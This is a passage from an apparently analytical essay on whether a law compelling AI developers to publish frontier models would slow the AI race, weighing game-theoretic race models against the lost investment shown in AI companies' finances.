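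The direction of the result stays the same under many changes to these inputs. With a takeoff of 36 months instead of 18, the common rule still cuts research to 0.15% and the risk to 4%. Halving the contest sensitivity lowers racing labs to 8% research and a 49% risk, still far above 6%. A low level of danger weakens the argument more. At a 5% chance of catastrophe, a month's delay at the racing speed reduces total danger by 0.31%, just above the common rule's hurdle of 0.25%. This reduction shrinks in proportion to the danger, so it would fall below the hurdle if the chance of catastrophe were under about 4%. Labs that shared everything would then have no reason to put less than half of their computing into research.

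Sharing might even speed the labs up. Gan measures shared research by the average share that the labs spend on it, so three labs that pool their work advance no faster than one lab working alone. Real labs would probably waste less effort repeating each other's experiments. If their research added up completely and danger still held them back, each could do a third as much and the pace would stay the same. If danger didn't hold them back, Gan's formula implies that three labs that each kept spending 50% would finish the takeoff in about 12.5 months instead of 18.

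Delay doesn't improve safety if safety knowledge doesn't build up over time. A slower takeoff then only means more months of exposure to risk, and labs wouldn't slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

So a lot depends on what lab leaders believe. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed that it would be better. Such statements are easy to make, but they are consistent with labs being willing to slow down if they could keep their place. If a developer thinks the danger is exaggerated, a mandate would have to stop that developer through lost profit alone.

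In the model, even worried labs consider only the future profits they would lose in a catastrophe, not the harm to everyone else. The coordinated pace is best for the labs as a group, but the public might well prefer a slower one.

### Who pays for the research

In Gan's model, computing power keeps doubling even if nobody can make money from it, and this greatly affects the result. Over the 69 months of the coordinated takeoff, computing power grows almost 3,000-fold, so by the end, the 0.06% used for research is more than three times what the racing labs use for research at the start. If computing power stayed at its starting level, the same 0.06% would take about 76 years to complete the takeoff. Labs would surely choose a larger share, but even at 50%, the takeoff would last about 32 months instead of 18.

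A mandate that cut developers' income would presumably slow the growth of computing power, so on this point the formal model probably understates how much a mandate would slow AI development.

The model also leaves out what labs spend on research and counts only the effect of that research on the shared frontier. In practice, a lab that publishes everything pays the full cost of work that helps its rivals just as much. The AI Futures Project relies on this effect in a proposal to make labs publish whatever they do with part of their computing power. A company that used that part for capability research would "internalize the full cost of the compute while sharing the benefits" with its competitors.

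Suppose we add a cost to the condition in Proposition 3, so that bringing the shared frontier forward by a month costs a lab 0.1% of its expected payoff. The lab then stops when the value of a month reaches 0.15%, whereas an industry that split the cost among three labs would continue until about 0.22%. The labs would therefore go slower than the coordinated pace, each hoping that another would pay for the next step. Proposition 3 also doesn't determine how the labs divide the shared work, and the cost would give them a reason to disagree about it.

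### What a mandate would leave unpublished

Proposition 3 is about capability findings, which most open releases don't include. A lab that publishes only its model's weights still has capability knowledge that its rivals lack, so it still has a reason to race.

A full release comes closer to sharing everything, but a mandate would apply only to models above a threshold, and most research computing goes into other work. What a lab learned from that work would stay private until the lab used it in a model the law covered, and some of it would never be used in one. Gan notes that research kept outside the shared frontier gives labs a private reason to speed up again. Models that a company uses only internally are the clearest example.

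An exclusive period also brings back part of the contest. By Gan's formula, a lab six months ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 44% of the time instead of 33%. Even a three-month exclusive period would keep the findings from the most dangerous part of the race private until it was over. At racing speed, progress accelerates so sharply that the labs cover the second half of the distance in the last three months of the takeoff, and Gan puts three-quarters of the danger in those months.

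Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study the effect of a delay when rivals can see each other's progress but can't use it. Two firms choose how fast to advance, while safety improves at a steady rate regardless of their choices. If the stronger firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

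If the risk is low, the firms race, and letting them see each other's models sooner doesn't help. If the risk is high enough, they can keep pace with safety however long it takes to see each other's models. At intermediate risk, they can hold back only because each expects the other to start racing if it cheats, and this works only when the delay is short enough. A firm that speeds up in secret builds a lead until its rival can see the new model, and it keeps that lead after the rival responds. The formal model has two firms and no sharing of findings, so it can't confirm Proposition 3. But it gives a separate reason to think that a long exclusive period would undo much of a mandate's effect, and its result that firms race when the risk is low matches Gan's.

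In *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms races at full speed until it stops for good. If a firm learns quickly enough that its rival has stopped, both eventually stop. If firms find out too slowly, stopping alone is pointless, and both can keep racing until disaster.

A release mandate would be a poor way to let rivals know that a developer had stopped. The developer would publish nothing, and a rival couldn't tell it from one that was still inside its exclusive period. If that period were six months, the rival would have to wait at least six months without a release to be sure, and longer if it suspected that the developer was hiding something.

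Faster detection doesn't always help in that model either. When the firms only partly trust each other, it can tempt each to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Even faster detection removes the problem. A mandate that improved transparency a little could therefore do worse than one that improved it a lot, or than no mandate.

### Labs abroad

Gan leaves foreign labs out of the model, but says that published findings would reach them. A lab in a country without a mandate could read everything the domestic labs published and publish nothing itself, so it would have their findings as well as its own. The domestic labs would no longer be racing each other, but they would all have a reason to race the foreign lab.

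Gan calculates that if a common rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best result is 7.7% research, a takeoff of 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so the 12-month case may be closer than the 69-month one to the choice American lawmakers would face.

Even a year may be too high an estimate, because it assumes that American labs keep their methods as secret as they can. The AI Futures Project thinks much of China's progress already comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. This is partly why it prefers total research transparency, the publication of all AI research, as part of an international deal. A mandate in one country would give away the algorithms as well as the models, and the year would get shorter.

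## Could compulsory release make the race closer instead?

A developer that can read its rivals' code and training methods catches up with them faster. This does no harm in Gan's model, where developers share everything immediately and nobody can win. Under an actual law, developers would publish late and hold back some research, so someone could still win, and the leader's smaller lead would leave it less time for safety.

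*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) argues that openness could make the race closer. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, wrote the report when the big technology companies still regularly published their AI research. The journal *Global Policy* published it the following year. He uses "openness" to mean something close to full release, in which developers put their source code in the public domain as promptly as they can and publish their algorithms and ideas freely.

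### Why a short lead is dangerous

Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. He expects that more of them would then work near the frontier, with smaller gaps between them.

Suppose that some necessary part of the controls takes six months to build, and that researchers can build it only once the rest of the AI works. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead could do it only by letting a less careful developer get ahead.

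The problem gets worse as the number of developers grows, because one careless developer is enough to cause it. If each developer independently has a one in ten chance of being willing to go ahead without the controls, the chance that at least one is willing is 27% among three developers and 88% among twenty. Gan's model has no careless lab, because its labs are identical and fear a catastrophe equally.

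Safety can also reduce performance. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead could accept this until it found a better method or persuaded others to accept the same limits, but in a close race it would lose.

He also suspects that openness helps safety research less than it helps other AI research, because safety researchers would share most of their work anyway. But he adds that developers fool themselves more easily about whether an AI is safe than about what it can do, so outside researchers with access to the best systems might improve safety most. A release mandate would give them that access.

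A common defence of openness is that many AIs would keep each other in check. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk's wish to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". But AIs built from the same code could share a flaw, and a law that spread copies of a few models widely would make this more likely.

Bostrom thinks openness has little downside while advanced AI is far off, because the knowledge would have spread by the time it mattered. A project could start open and close later, but then nobody could treat its openness as a promise to share. A release mandate with a cost threshold would reverse that order. It would exempt small, early models and require developers to publish the most advanced ones, where he thinks a lead matters most.

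### Teams that trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model this trade-off in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

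A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team wins.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can draw level by choosing s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. So it leaves the leader alone only if

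s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader picks the highest safety level that satisfies this, up to 1. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 90%.

Knowing about rivals makes disaster more likely. I calculated the chances of disaster below from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ = 2.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
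|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

With n teams, a team that knows nothing expects to win one time in n. Cutting its safety s by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s·e. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous by the same amount, which matters only if the team wins. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en).

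A team that knows it is weak cuts safety further than a strong team does, because it can win only if every other team is weaker still, and so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team with capability 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, and one with capability 1.8 chooses 0.9. When teams know everyone's capability, the danger comes from close finishes instead.

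In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, but knowing everyone's capability is sometimes safer than knowing only their own. With two teams, and enmity and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 67% if teams know everyone's capability and 78% if they know only their own.

A mandate would move developers towards full knowledge of each other's models, but probably not far, since rivals can already buy access to those models and test them. They can't see each other's next models, which would stay hidden under a mandate until their release dates. The loss of the leading developer's advantage looks like the larger effect.

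The model fits the last stretch of a race with a finish line, which is also the situation that worries Bostrom. In the model, each team chooses its safety level once, only the winner's AI can do any harm, and no team learns from another. It applies less well to a market in which several companies sell similar AI models year after year.

### When losing costs less

The rule s = Δ/e also provides a reply to Bostrom. A release mandate would shrink the lead, Δ, but it would also shrink the enmity, e, because a company that came second could sell the winner's model. Bostrom accepts the principle, writing that the more developers expect to share in the benefits even if they lose, the less reason they have to put speed before safety.

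Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, worked this out for a different policy. Under a Windfall Clause, firms promise to give a large share of any enormous AI profits to good causes. If the winner gives away a share τ, enmity falls from e to

e · (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

where d measures how little the firms care about those causes. At d = 0 they value the donations as much as their own profits, and giving away half halves the enmity. At d = 0.5, it falls by a third. At d = 1 they get nothing from the donations, and enmity doesn't fall at all.

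The last case means that a mandate doesn't make anyone safer just by shrinking the prize. Suppose winning is worth $10 billion and losing $2 billion, so that enmity is 0.8. A law that halves both figures leaves enmity at 0.8, and the teams behave exactly as before. Enmity falls only if the loser's payoff rises as a share of the winner's. If a short exclusive period brought the figures to $5 billion and $3 billion, enmity would fall to 0.4. If there were no exclusive period and every company earned the same from the published model, it would fall to zero.

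Whether a mandate helps then depends on whether the lead or the enmity falls further. The cases here are invented and again use the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. They have three teams that know each other's capabilities, with μ = 2 and enmity 1, and a mandate that halves the spread of capabilities.

| | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| No mandate | 53% |
| Spread halves, enmity stays the same | 75% |
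| Spread and enmity both halve | 53% |
| Spread halves, enmity falls to a quarter | 32% |
| Spread and enmity both halve, and seven more teams join | 82% |

The reply to Bostrom works best when companies care only about profit and the exclusive period is close to zero, because enmity then almost disappears and it doesn't matter how close the teams are. A long exclusive period weakens the reply by preserving much of the reward for winning. Newcomers also weaken it. With ten teams, enmity would have to fall to about a sixth of its original level to keep the risk at 53%.

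Competing costs teams nothing in this model, so none of them drops out. The case for a mandate, however, is that companies would stop building unprofitable models. But the companies that stopped would be the ones that cared most about money. Those left would be racing for prestige or power, and publication does much less to reduce their enmity. Also, in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race once the market is larger than a critical size, even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them.

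One experiment gives the mandate some support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in an imaginary race, to see whether they responded to the danger, their own taste for risk or their position. Falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. A law that helped trailing developers catch up would leave fewer of them in that position, but it could also leave more of them slightly behind. A laboratory game is also weak evidence about how companies behave.

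A closer race might even help developers cooperate. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which a firm that is behind always races until it catches up. The leader may pause while this happens, because it expects both firms to keep pace with safety once they are level. If a mandate brought them level, the lagging firm would no longer need to race to catch up.

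The leader has to judge correctly whether its rival will ease off too. In one example, the leader eases off but its rival never does, and the leader ends up worse off than if it had raced from the start, though only by about 1.5%.

### How much trust a pause needs

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, is about whether a firm can expect its rival to stop. In the model, firms learn late, or not at all, that a rival has stopped. Each firm may also suspect that its rival is of a type that never stops. Trust is the probability each firm assigns to its rival being rational.

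Their main example has a discount rate of 10% and a disaster rate of one a year while anybody races. (They leave the unit of time open, and I have taken it as a year.) Let the news that a firm has stopped take two years on average to reach its rival. Their formulas then give these values, in years of current profit:

- If both stop now, each gets 10.
- If a firm's rival has stopped but the firm races on until it hears, it gets about 5.5.
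- If both race until disaster, each gets about 1.2.
- If a firm stops and its rival never does, it gets about 0.7.

Suppose the two firms agree on a date to stop. A firm that stops on that date without waiting for proof gains about 4.5 if its rival is rational and loses about 0.4 if it isn't, so stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a rational rival is above roughly 9%. Without an agreed date, stopping first is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 17%.

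Below the lower figure, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between the two figures, the firms may stop together or race forever. Above the higher figure, two rational firms can still fail to stop, but the risk falls quickly as trust grows. If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is rational, the risk is at most about 4%.

These thresholds are low because racing is almost suicidal in the example. Faster news can also hurt before it helps. With trust at about 8%, the firms can stop together if news takes three years to arrive. If it takes one year, each firm would rather wait for proof, and they race in every equilibrium. If it takes six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

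Clark, in issue 468 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, sums up the lesson as "trust, but verify". He thinks a slowdown would require companies to share information about their progress, along with tools for checking that they tell the truth, much as nuclear arms control did.

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous when teams learn how strong their rivals are, because they then know how much safety they can give up. In the newer model, teams learn whether a rival has stopped, and if they learn it fast enough the race becomes safer because they can stop too. A published AI model mostly reveals its developer's strength, which is the kind of information Armstrong and colleagues studied.

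A mandate wouldn't build much trust between developers either. If it brought new developers into the race, as Bostrom expects openness to do, each firm would have more rivals that might never stop racing.

The paper's closing discussion raises a further difficulty for publication. In the main model, the danger ends when both firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that persists, as it would with published weights, which nobody can recall. A firm then stops only when the extra profit from going further, as a yearly percentage, is no more than

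(yearly rise in the danger) / (discount rate + current danger)

Suppose a firm's yearly risk of losing everything rises by two percentage points a year and the discount rate is 10%. If the current risk is 5% a year, the firm stops once further progress adds less than 13% a year to its profit. If the current risk is 30%, it stops only when progress adds less than 5%. A firm at higher risk has less to protect, so it races for longer. A mandate that left dangerous models in circulation could therefore keep companies racing when they would otherwise have slowed down.

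### Races between states

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, distinguishes two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The argument for compulsory release is mostly about the race between companies.

Commenters on *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* thought that open models would encourage a race between governments. An open model makes it easier to train a better closed one, and a government cares much less than a company about the lost profit. One suggestion was that a government may believe that the first country to get far enough ahead could win any military, economic or cultural contest. On that view, a government would spend almost anything to get a large lead, but would see little value in a small one, even if it would earn a company good money.

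The argument about stolen weights points the other way, because publication, like theft, would stop either state from keeping a lead for long.

Which argument applies depends on whether the law covers the models that states care about. If it covered every developer in both countries, including military laboratories, neither government could hope to get far ahead. If it covered only commercial models, each government could build a secret model on top of the best published one, which would make the state project cheaper without reducing the benefit of winning.

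A mandate in the United States alone would be worse for American caution. Without one, China would need an estimated year to catch up, which is long enough for Bostrom's six months of work on controls. Under a mandate with a three-month exclusive period, Chinese developers would have the American model, its code and its training details three months after it went on sale. They would still need the chips to use them, but an American developer could no longer count on having six months to spare.

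In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the lead would shrink while the enmity stayed about the same, and in that case the risk rose from 53% to 75%. In return, American developers would mostly get only weights, from companies such as Moonshot.

Distillation may already be closing much of the gap that compulsory release would close, as in the disputed case of Kimi K3. If the AI Futures Project is right that distillation accounts for much of China's progress, American developers have a shorter lead than one would expect from their spending, and they would lose less under a mandate than its critics fear. Estimates already put open models behind closed ones by about the length of the pause in Bostrom's example.

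Publication would still add a good deal. Distillation copies what a finished model does but not the methods that produced it, so the copier has to wait for each new model to go on sale. With the code and training details, a Chinese developer could start building the next model itself. It could also do both, distilling an American model during the exclusive period and then reading how the developer made it.

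Washington would probably not accept this for long. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground. A government under that pressure could repeal the mandate or exempt models it considered vital to national security. With an exemption, commercial developers would publish their work while the government funded a secret project that used all of it.

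## How much investment would be lost, and is that a cost or the aim?

People who worry that compulsory release would make the race closer assume that developers could still afford to compete. The main objection to compulsory release is that most of them couldn't, because nobody would pay to develop a frontier model if the law then required its release.

### Costly to make, cheap to copy

NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, from the US Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications, groups AI models with books and television shows because the first copy costs vastly more than the next one. Most of a car's price, by contrast, pays for building that particular car. Anyone who obtains a finished AI model can sell it for little more than the cost of running it, so its developer has no way to recover what it spent.

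Economists call this a problem of appropriability, because a company invests in an idea only as far as it can appropriate, or capture, the idea's value. Bostrom traces the argument to Joseph Schumpeter (1942) and Kenneth Arrow (1962). It involves a trade-off between static efficiency (making the best use of existing ideas) and dynamic efficiency (getting new ones). An existing AI model does the most good if everyone can have it at cost, but a company that always has to sell at cost can't pay for the next model. Patents, like the exclusive period, are a compromise between the two kinds of efficiency.

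Bostrom considered a general rule pushing AI developers toward openness, such as a regulatory requirement, and doubted that anyone could say in general whether it would speed up or slow down research. Companies would earn less from new ideas, but they would also waste less effort negotiating over patents and repeating rivals' secret work. If the rule slowed progress slightly, the public could still gain, because everyone would get today's AI at cost. If it slowed progress a lot, he thought the loss would "plausibly dwarf" that gain, so the amount of investment lost matters.

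### How long a model earns its premium

GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of language model performance, for about a year. Since then the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models on this index by four months on average.

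A few weeks or months is not long to earn back billions of dollars. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated GPT-5's profits. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for single models, so they counted everything it sold between 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, and 11 December, when GPT-5.2 replaced it. Revenue was about $6 billion. Running the models cost $4 billion, and salaries, marketing and administration used up roughly all of the remaining $2 billion gross profit. Yet OpenAI had spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release.

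OpenAI replaced GPT-5 two months before a six-month exclusive period would have ended. Immediate release, however, would have eliminated most of the $2 billion.

But GPT-5 failed to pay for itself even without a mandate, and OpenAI still found the money to build it. Much of the reason is that investors are paying for later models, which they expect to earn far more. Sevilla and colleagues compare this with Uber, which lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. Investors that patient care less about what a mandate would do to this year's sales than about whether the profitable years would ever come.

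Amodei is more optimistic about the industry. He argues that each model makes money, and that companies lose money only because they are already paying for the next, much more expensive one. Dubach notes in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that each model in Amodei's simplified example earns twice its training cost. If that income arrived evenly over a year, a six-month exclusive period would only recover the training cost, leaving nothing towards a bigger successor.

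### What Anthropic's accounts suggest

Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. In the first half of the year, customers paid it $16.3 billion, and serving them cost $2.4 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). After marketing costs and cloud companies' cut for reselling its models, it kept about $10.8 billion, or 66 cents of each dollar. It spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and its own use of Claude. After it also paid researchers and other staff, it had an operating loss of $693 million, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

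The share of the $10.8 billion that a mandate would take depends on the age of the models customers pay for. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. If developers could keep each model exclusive for six months, publication would directly affect less than a fifth of Anthropic's sales.

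The estimates below apply that share to the half-year accounts. They assume that a developer earns only enough from a published model to cover the cost of running it, and that marketing and reselling costs fall in proportion to profitable sales.

| | Left from six months of sales | Share of the $5.9 billion in research computing it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| No mandate | $10.8 billion | 181% |
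| Release after six months, newer models sell as before | $8.6 billion | 145% |
| Release after six months, newer models earn half as much | $4.3 billion | 73% |
| Immediate release, a quarter of customers (by revenue) keep paying today's prices | $2.7 billion | 45% |
| Immediate release, no customer does | Nothing | 0% |

The halving in the third row is a guess. The weights of a six-month-old model would rarely give rivals much they didn't already have, but the training details might. If rivals used them to catch up, Anthropic would have to cut the price of its newest models as well, and the rule would hurt the company more than it first appeared to.

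If Anthropic had to publish its models immediately, it could cover its research computing only if customers who supply about 55% of its revenue kept paying today's prices. It's hard to say whether that many would. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) predicts that a lead on benchmarks will fade within six to 12 months but that switching costs will last, because customers have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, deep into their software systems. The retention figure in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) also implies that existing customers spend about nine times what they did a year ago. But Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* reports that many customers have no long-term contract, and that five of them supply about a quarter of revenue. Five large companies can probably switch suppliers if it cuts most of their bill.

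Figures from Vercel, a platform that passes software developers' requests to different AI models, also suggest that customer loyalty is limited. TechCentral.ie reports that open models processed more than half of the text Vercel handled in August, up from 13% in April, while Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending. Those customers seem to pay extra where the closed model is better, an advantage that immediate release would remove.

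The six-month rule would have looked much harsher a year earlier. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic kept only 2 cents of each dollar of revenue, about $23 million, and had $1.2 billion of research computing to pay for. Investors covered the difference because they expected the company to grow. A rule that a large company could withstand might therefore stop a newcomer from becoming large. Bostrom expected openness to bring more developers up to the frontier, but they would have to survive on six months' income at a time, and many might not. In Gan's model, losing them would help, because labs race less hard when there are fewer of them.

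Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within a year, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. At the third-quarter pace, that $70 billion would take all of its revenue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) gives its cash and short-term investments as about $132 billion, which would cover less than two years of payments at that level. The payments grow later, and Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals, most of which Anthropic can't get out of, will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver.

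If having to publish its models immediately bankrupted a company that rents its chips, the suppliers would still have the chips and would rent them to somebody else, probably for less. A mandate passed in 2027 would therefore reduce research funding well before it slowed the growth of computing power. For a few years, training a very large model might be cheaper for anyone who still wanted to do it.

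OpenAI depends even more on investors. In the second quarter of 2026 it had $6.7 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $12.3 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Customers paid for about a third of its spending. Investors, and staff who took part of their pay in shares, covered the rest. A mandate would affect such a company mainly by changing how much people expect its future models to earn. These expectations are high across the industry. Anthropic's revenue target for 2028 is $190 billion to $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). Investors who already assume that each model lasts only a few months might not lower their expectations much for a six-month rule, but they probably couldn't keep them under immediate release.

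### Who would still pay

Bostrom listed several reasons companies would keep doing research in an open regime, but few of those reasons could justify the cost of a frontier model today.

A developer could still host its own models. If Anthropic kept every customer and charged 20% more than the $2.4 billion it spent on serving them, it would make about $0.5 billion in six months, enough for perhaps one final training run but only a twelfth of its research computing. Bostrom also thought that an inventor would have a short natural monopoly, because rivals take time to understand and use a new idea. That is true of training methods but much less so of weights, which a hosting company can download and start selling within days.

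Products built on top of a model could earn more. Claude Code was bringing in $2.5 billion a year when PitchBook wrote. A good programming tool would still be worth paying for if the model inside it were free, but its maker would not need to train that model. It could wait for another company to publish one and spend the savings on the tool.

Research done to maintain a company's skill has the same problem. Economists call a company's ability to understand and apply other people's discoveries its "absorptive capacity", which it maintains by making some discoveries of its own. That would justify a good research team but hardly a model costing billions, because a team can stay skilled while following other developers. Researchers also like to publish, and Bostrom thought companies would accept openness partly to recruit the best of them. A mandate would weaken this incentive too, since every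 large developer would have to offer the same freedom.

Bostrom mentions a stranger source of income, which is trading on early knowledge that an important technology works. A developer about to publish a model that would make some companies' software worthless could first bet against those companies' shares. The profits might be large, but they would depend on surprise, so developers would have a reason to hide their progress until release.

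Sellers of chips and computing have a much better reason to pay. Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore. Rivals can copy the method, but the company still profits because it owns some of the ore. Nvidia and the cloud companies are in a similar position, because every free model needs chips to run on. A Morningstar analyst quoted by TechCentral.ie expects total spending on AI to hold up even if prices fell by 90%, provided use keeps growing at its present pace. If the models were free, most of that spending would go to whoever supplied the computing.

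Companies that sell computing already fund a good part of frontier model development. Daily Sabah reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and that Google has committed up to $40 billion. If developers had to publish their largest models, each free model would increase demand for computing from all of these companies, whoever trained it, so each would prefer that another paid for the training. A company with a large enough share of the computing market would still gain enough to pay for it alone. Google and Meta could also use their advertising income, which Anthropic doesn't have.

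Governments could pay to train large models if they chose to. The plan for a shared American computing resource for academics, described by NTIA, had a proposed budget of $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. That might pay for one final training run a year, with nothing left for experiments. In 2024 Meta alone expected to spend over $7 billion on chips. A government that saw a military need would spend far more than $430 million, but it probably wouldn't want to publish the models.

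### Would a slower frontier be a loss?

Requiring immediate release would therefore remove most of the private money for frontier models, and allowing a six-month delay would remove a smaller and much less certain amount. Losing this money would slow the growth of AI's abilities, cut funding for safety work and applications, and change who pays for whatever research continues. Critics count these effects as one loss, but a person could welcome any one of them and regret the others.

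The case against slowing down is that AI could do a great deal of good. For example, Bostrom suggests that self-driving vehicles might one day nearly eliminate road accidents, which killed an estimated 1.2 million people a year when he wrote. Suppose a year's delay led to that many extra deaths. Lowering the risk of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people by 0.015 percentage points would save as many lives on average. If the delay instead led to 60 million extra deaths, about as many as occur worldwide in a year, it would have to lower the risk by 0.75 points.

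Someone who thinks the danger is as high as in Gan's account of racing labs, and that an extra year would reduce it, will think the benefit of waiting easily exceeds either figure. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny, or that safety researchers can't do much until more powerful systems exist, will think the delay causes a year of needless deaths. Bostrom adds that the answer may also depend on whether one cares mainly about people alive now or equally about all future generations, because a catastrophe would harm future generations far more than a delay would.

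In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei wrote that his primary concern was authoritarian governments building more powerful models than America's and using them for lasting military superiority or repression. A mandate that slowed only American companies would make this more likely. But he also argues that China can't overtake the United States without American chips, and that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. A supporter of the mandate could reply that if Chinese developers keep up partly by copying American models, they would slow down when the Americans did. This reply is much weaker if Chinese developers also receive the American code and training methods, and it doesn't address Amodei's wish for a longer American lead.

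Developers sometimes say they would like to slow down, though it can be hard to tell why. Days before the news of OpenAI's second-quarter loss, Altman announced that OpenAI had paused some frontier training until its safety and security standards caught up. Sceptics replied that the company needed to stop burning cash before selling shares. Anthropic supports "pacing the frontier", but according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it will mostly do so only if the whole industry does. That condition is an argument for a rule that binds every developer, and a release mandate is one of several such rules.

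### Safety work and applications

The income that pays for larger models also pays for safety research. If Anthropic put 5% of its computing into safety, the share in Gan's model, that would have cost about $450 million in the first half of 2026. A company that has lost most of its income might well cut this work early, since it brings in no money directly. Delay helps only if safety research shrinks less than capability research. If both fell by half, developers would take twice as long to reach each level of ability but would have done no more safety work by then.

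Supporters can answer that $900 million a year is small enough for governments or charities to replace, though it's twice the amount requested in the plan for academic computing and covers only one company. They can also point to outside researchers. NTIA expects open weights to help them audit models and study their biases, and notes that some research needs deeper access than closed models may offer. Amodei doubts that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop. Whether more access would make up for less money probably depends on how much of the work needs the developer's own staff and unpublished models.

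Critics have a weaker case for applications, at least at first. In six months, Anthropic's customers paid $13.9 billion more than it cost to serve them. If they had paid only that cost, they could have spent the difference on their own products, and people who found the models too expensive could have started using them. NTIA expects open models to make it cheaper for small companies to enter markets for AI products. It also warns that developers of open models generally don't see how people use them, and so lose information that closed developers use to improve theirs.

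The loss to applications would come later, when the stronger models that some new products needed didn't appear. In Schumpeter's terms, the public would get more out of the AI it already had but wait longer for better AI. Supporters of a mandate can say that businesses have barely begun to use existing models. That is plausible for office software, but a patient who needs a drug that only a stronger model could find would still have to wait longer for it.

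### Who would control what was left

If private investors left, governments and companies that sell computing power would pay for a larger share of frontier research, and both have aims of their own. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft already sell Anthropic computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Without its own income, a company like Anthropic would have little to bargain with. NTIA warns that open weights could make the market look competitive while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff.

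Anthropic argues that it has to keep control in a few hands to reduce AI's risks, and its founders will hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters after it sells shares. A critic could say that requiring developers to publish their models would remove the companies set up with safety in mind and leave the field to companies that sell chips. The strength of this objection depends on how good those companies' arrangements are. thezvi thinks the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board looks like a good governance body but not a safety body.

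Supporters can reasonably reply that Amazon or Nvidia would have to publish too, so neither could keep the best model to itself. A chip seller also gains when people use AI more, whether or not its own model comes first, so it has less reason to rush a release to beat a rival by a month. It would still want models to grow, since bigger ones need more chips, and it might hurry for that reason.

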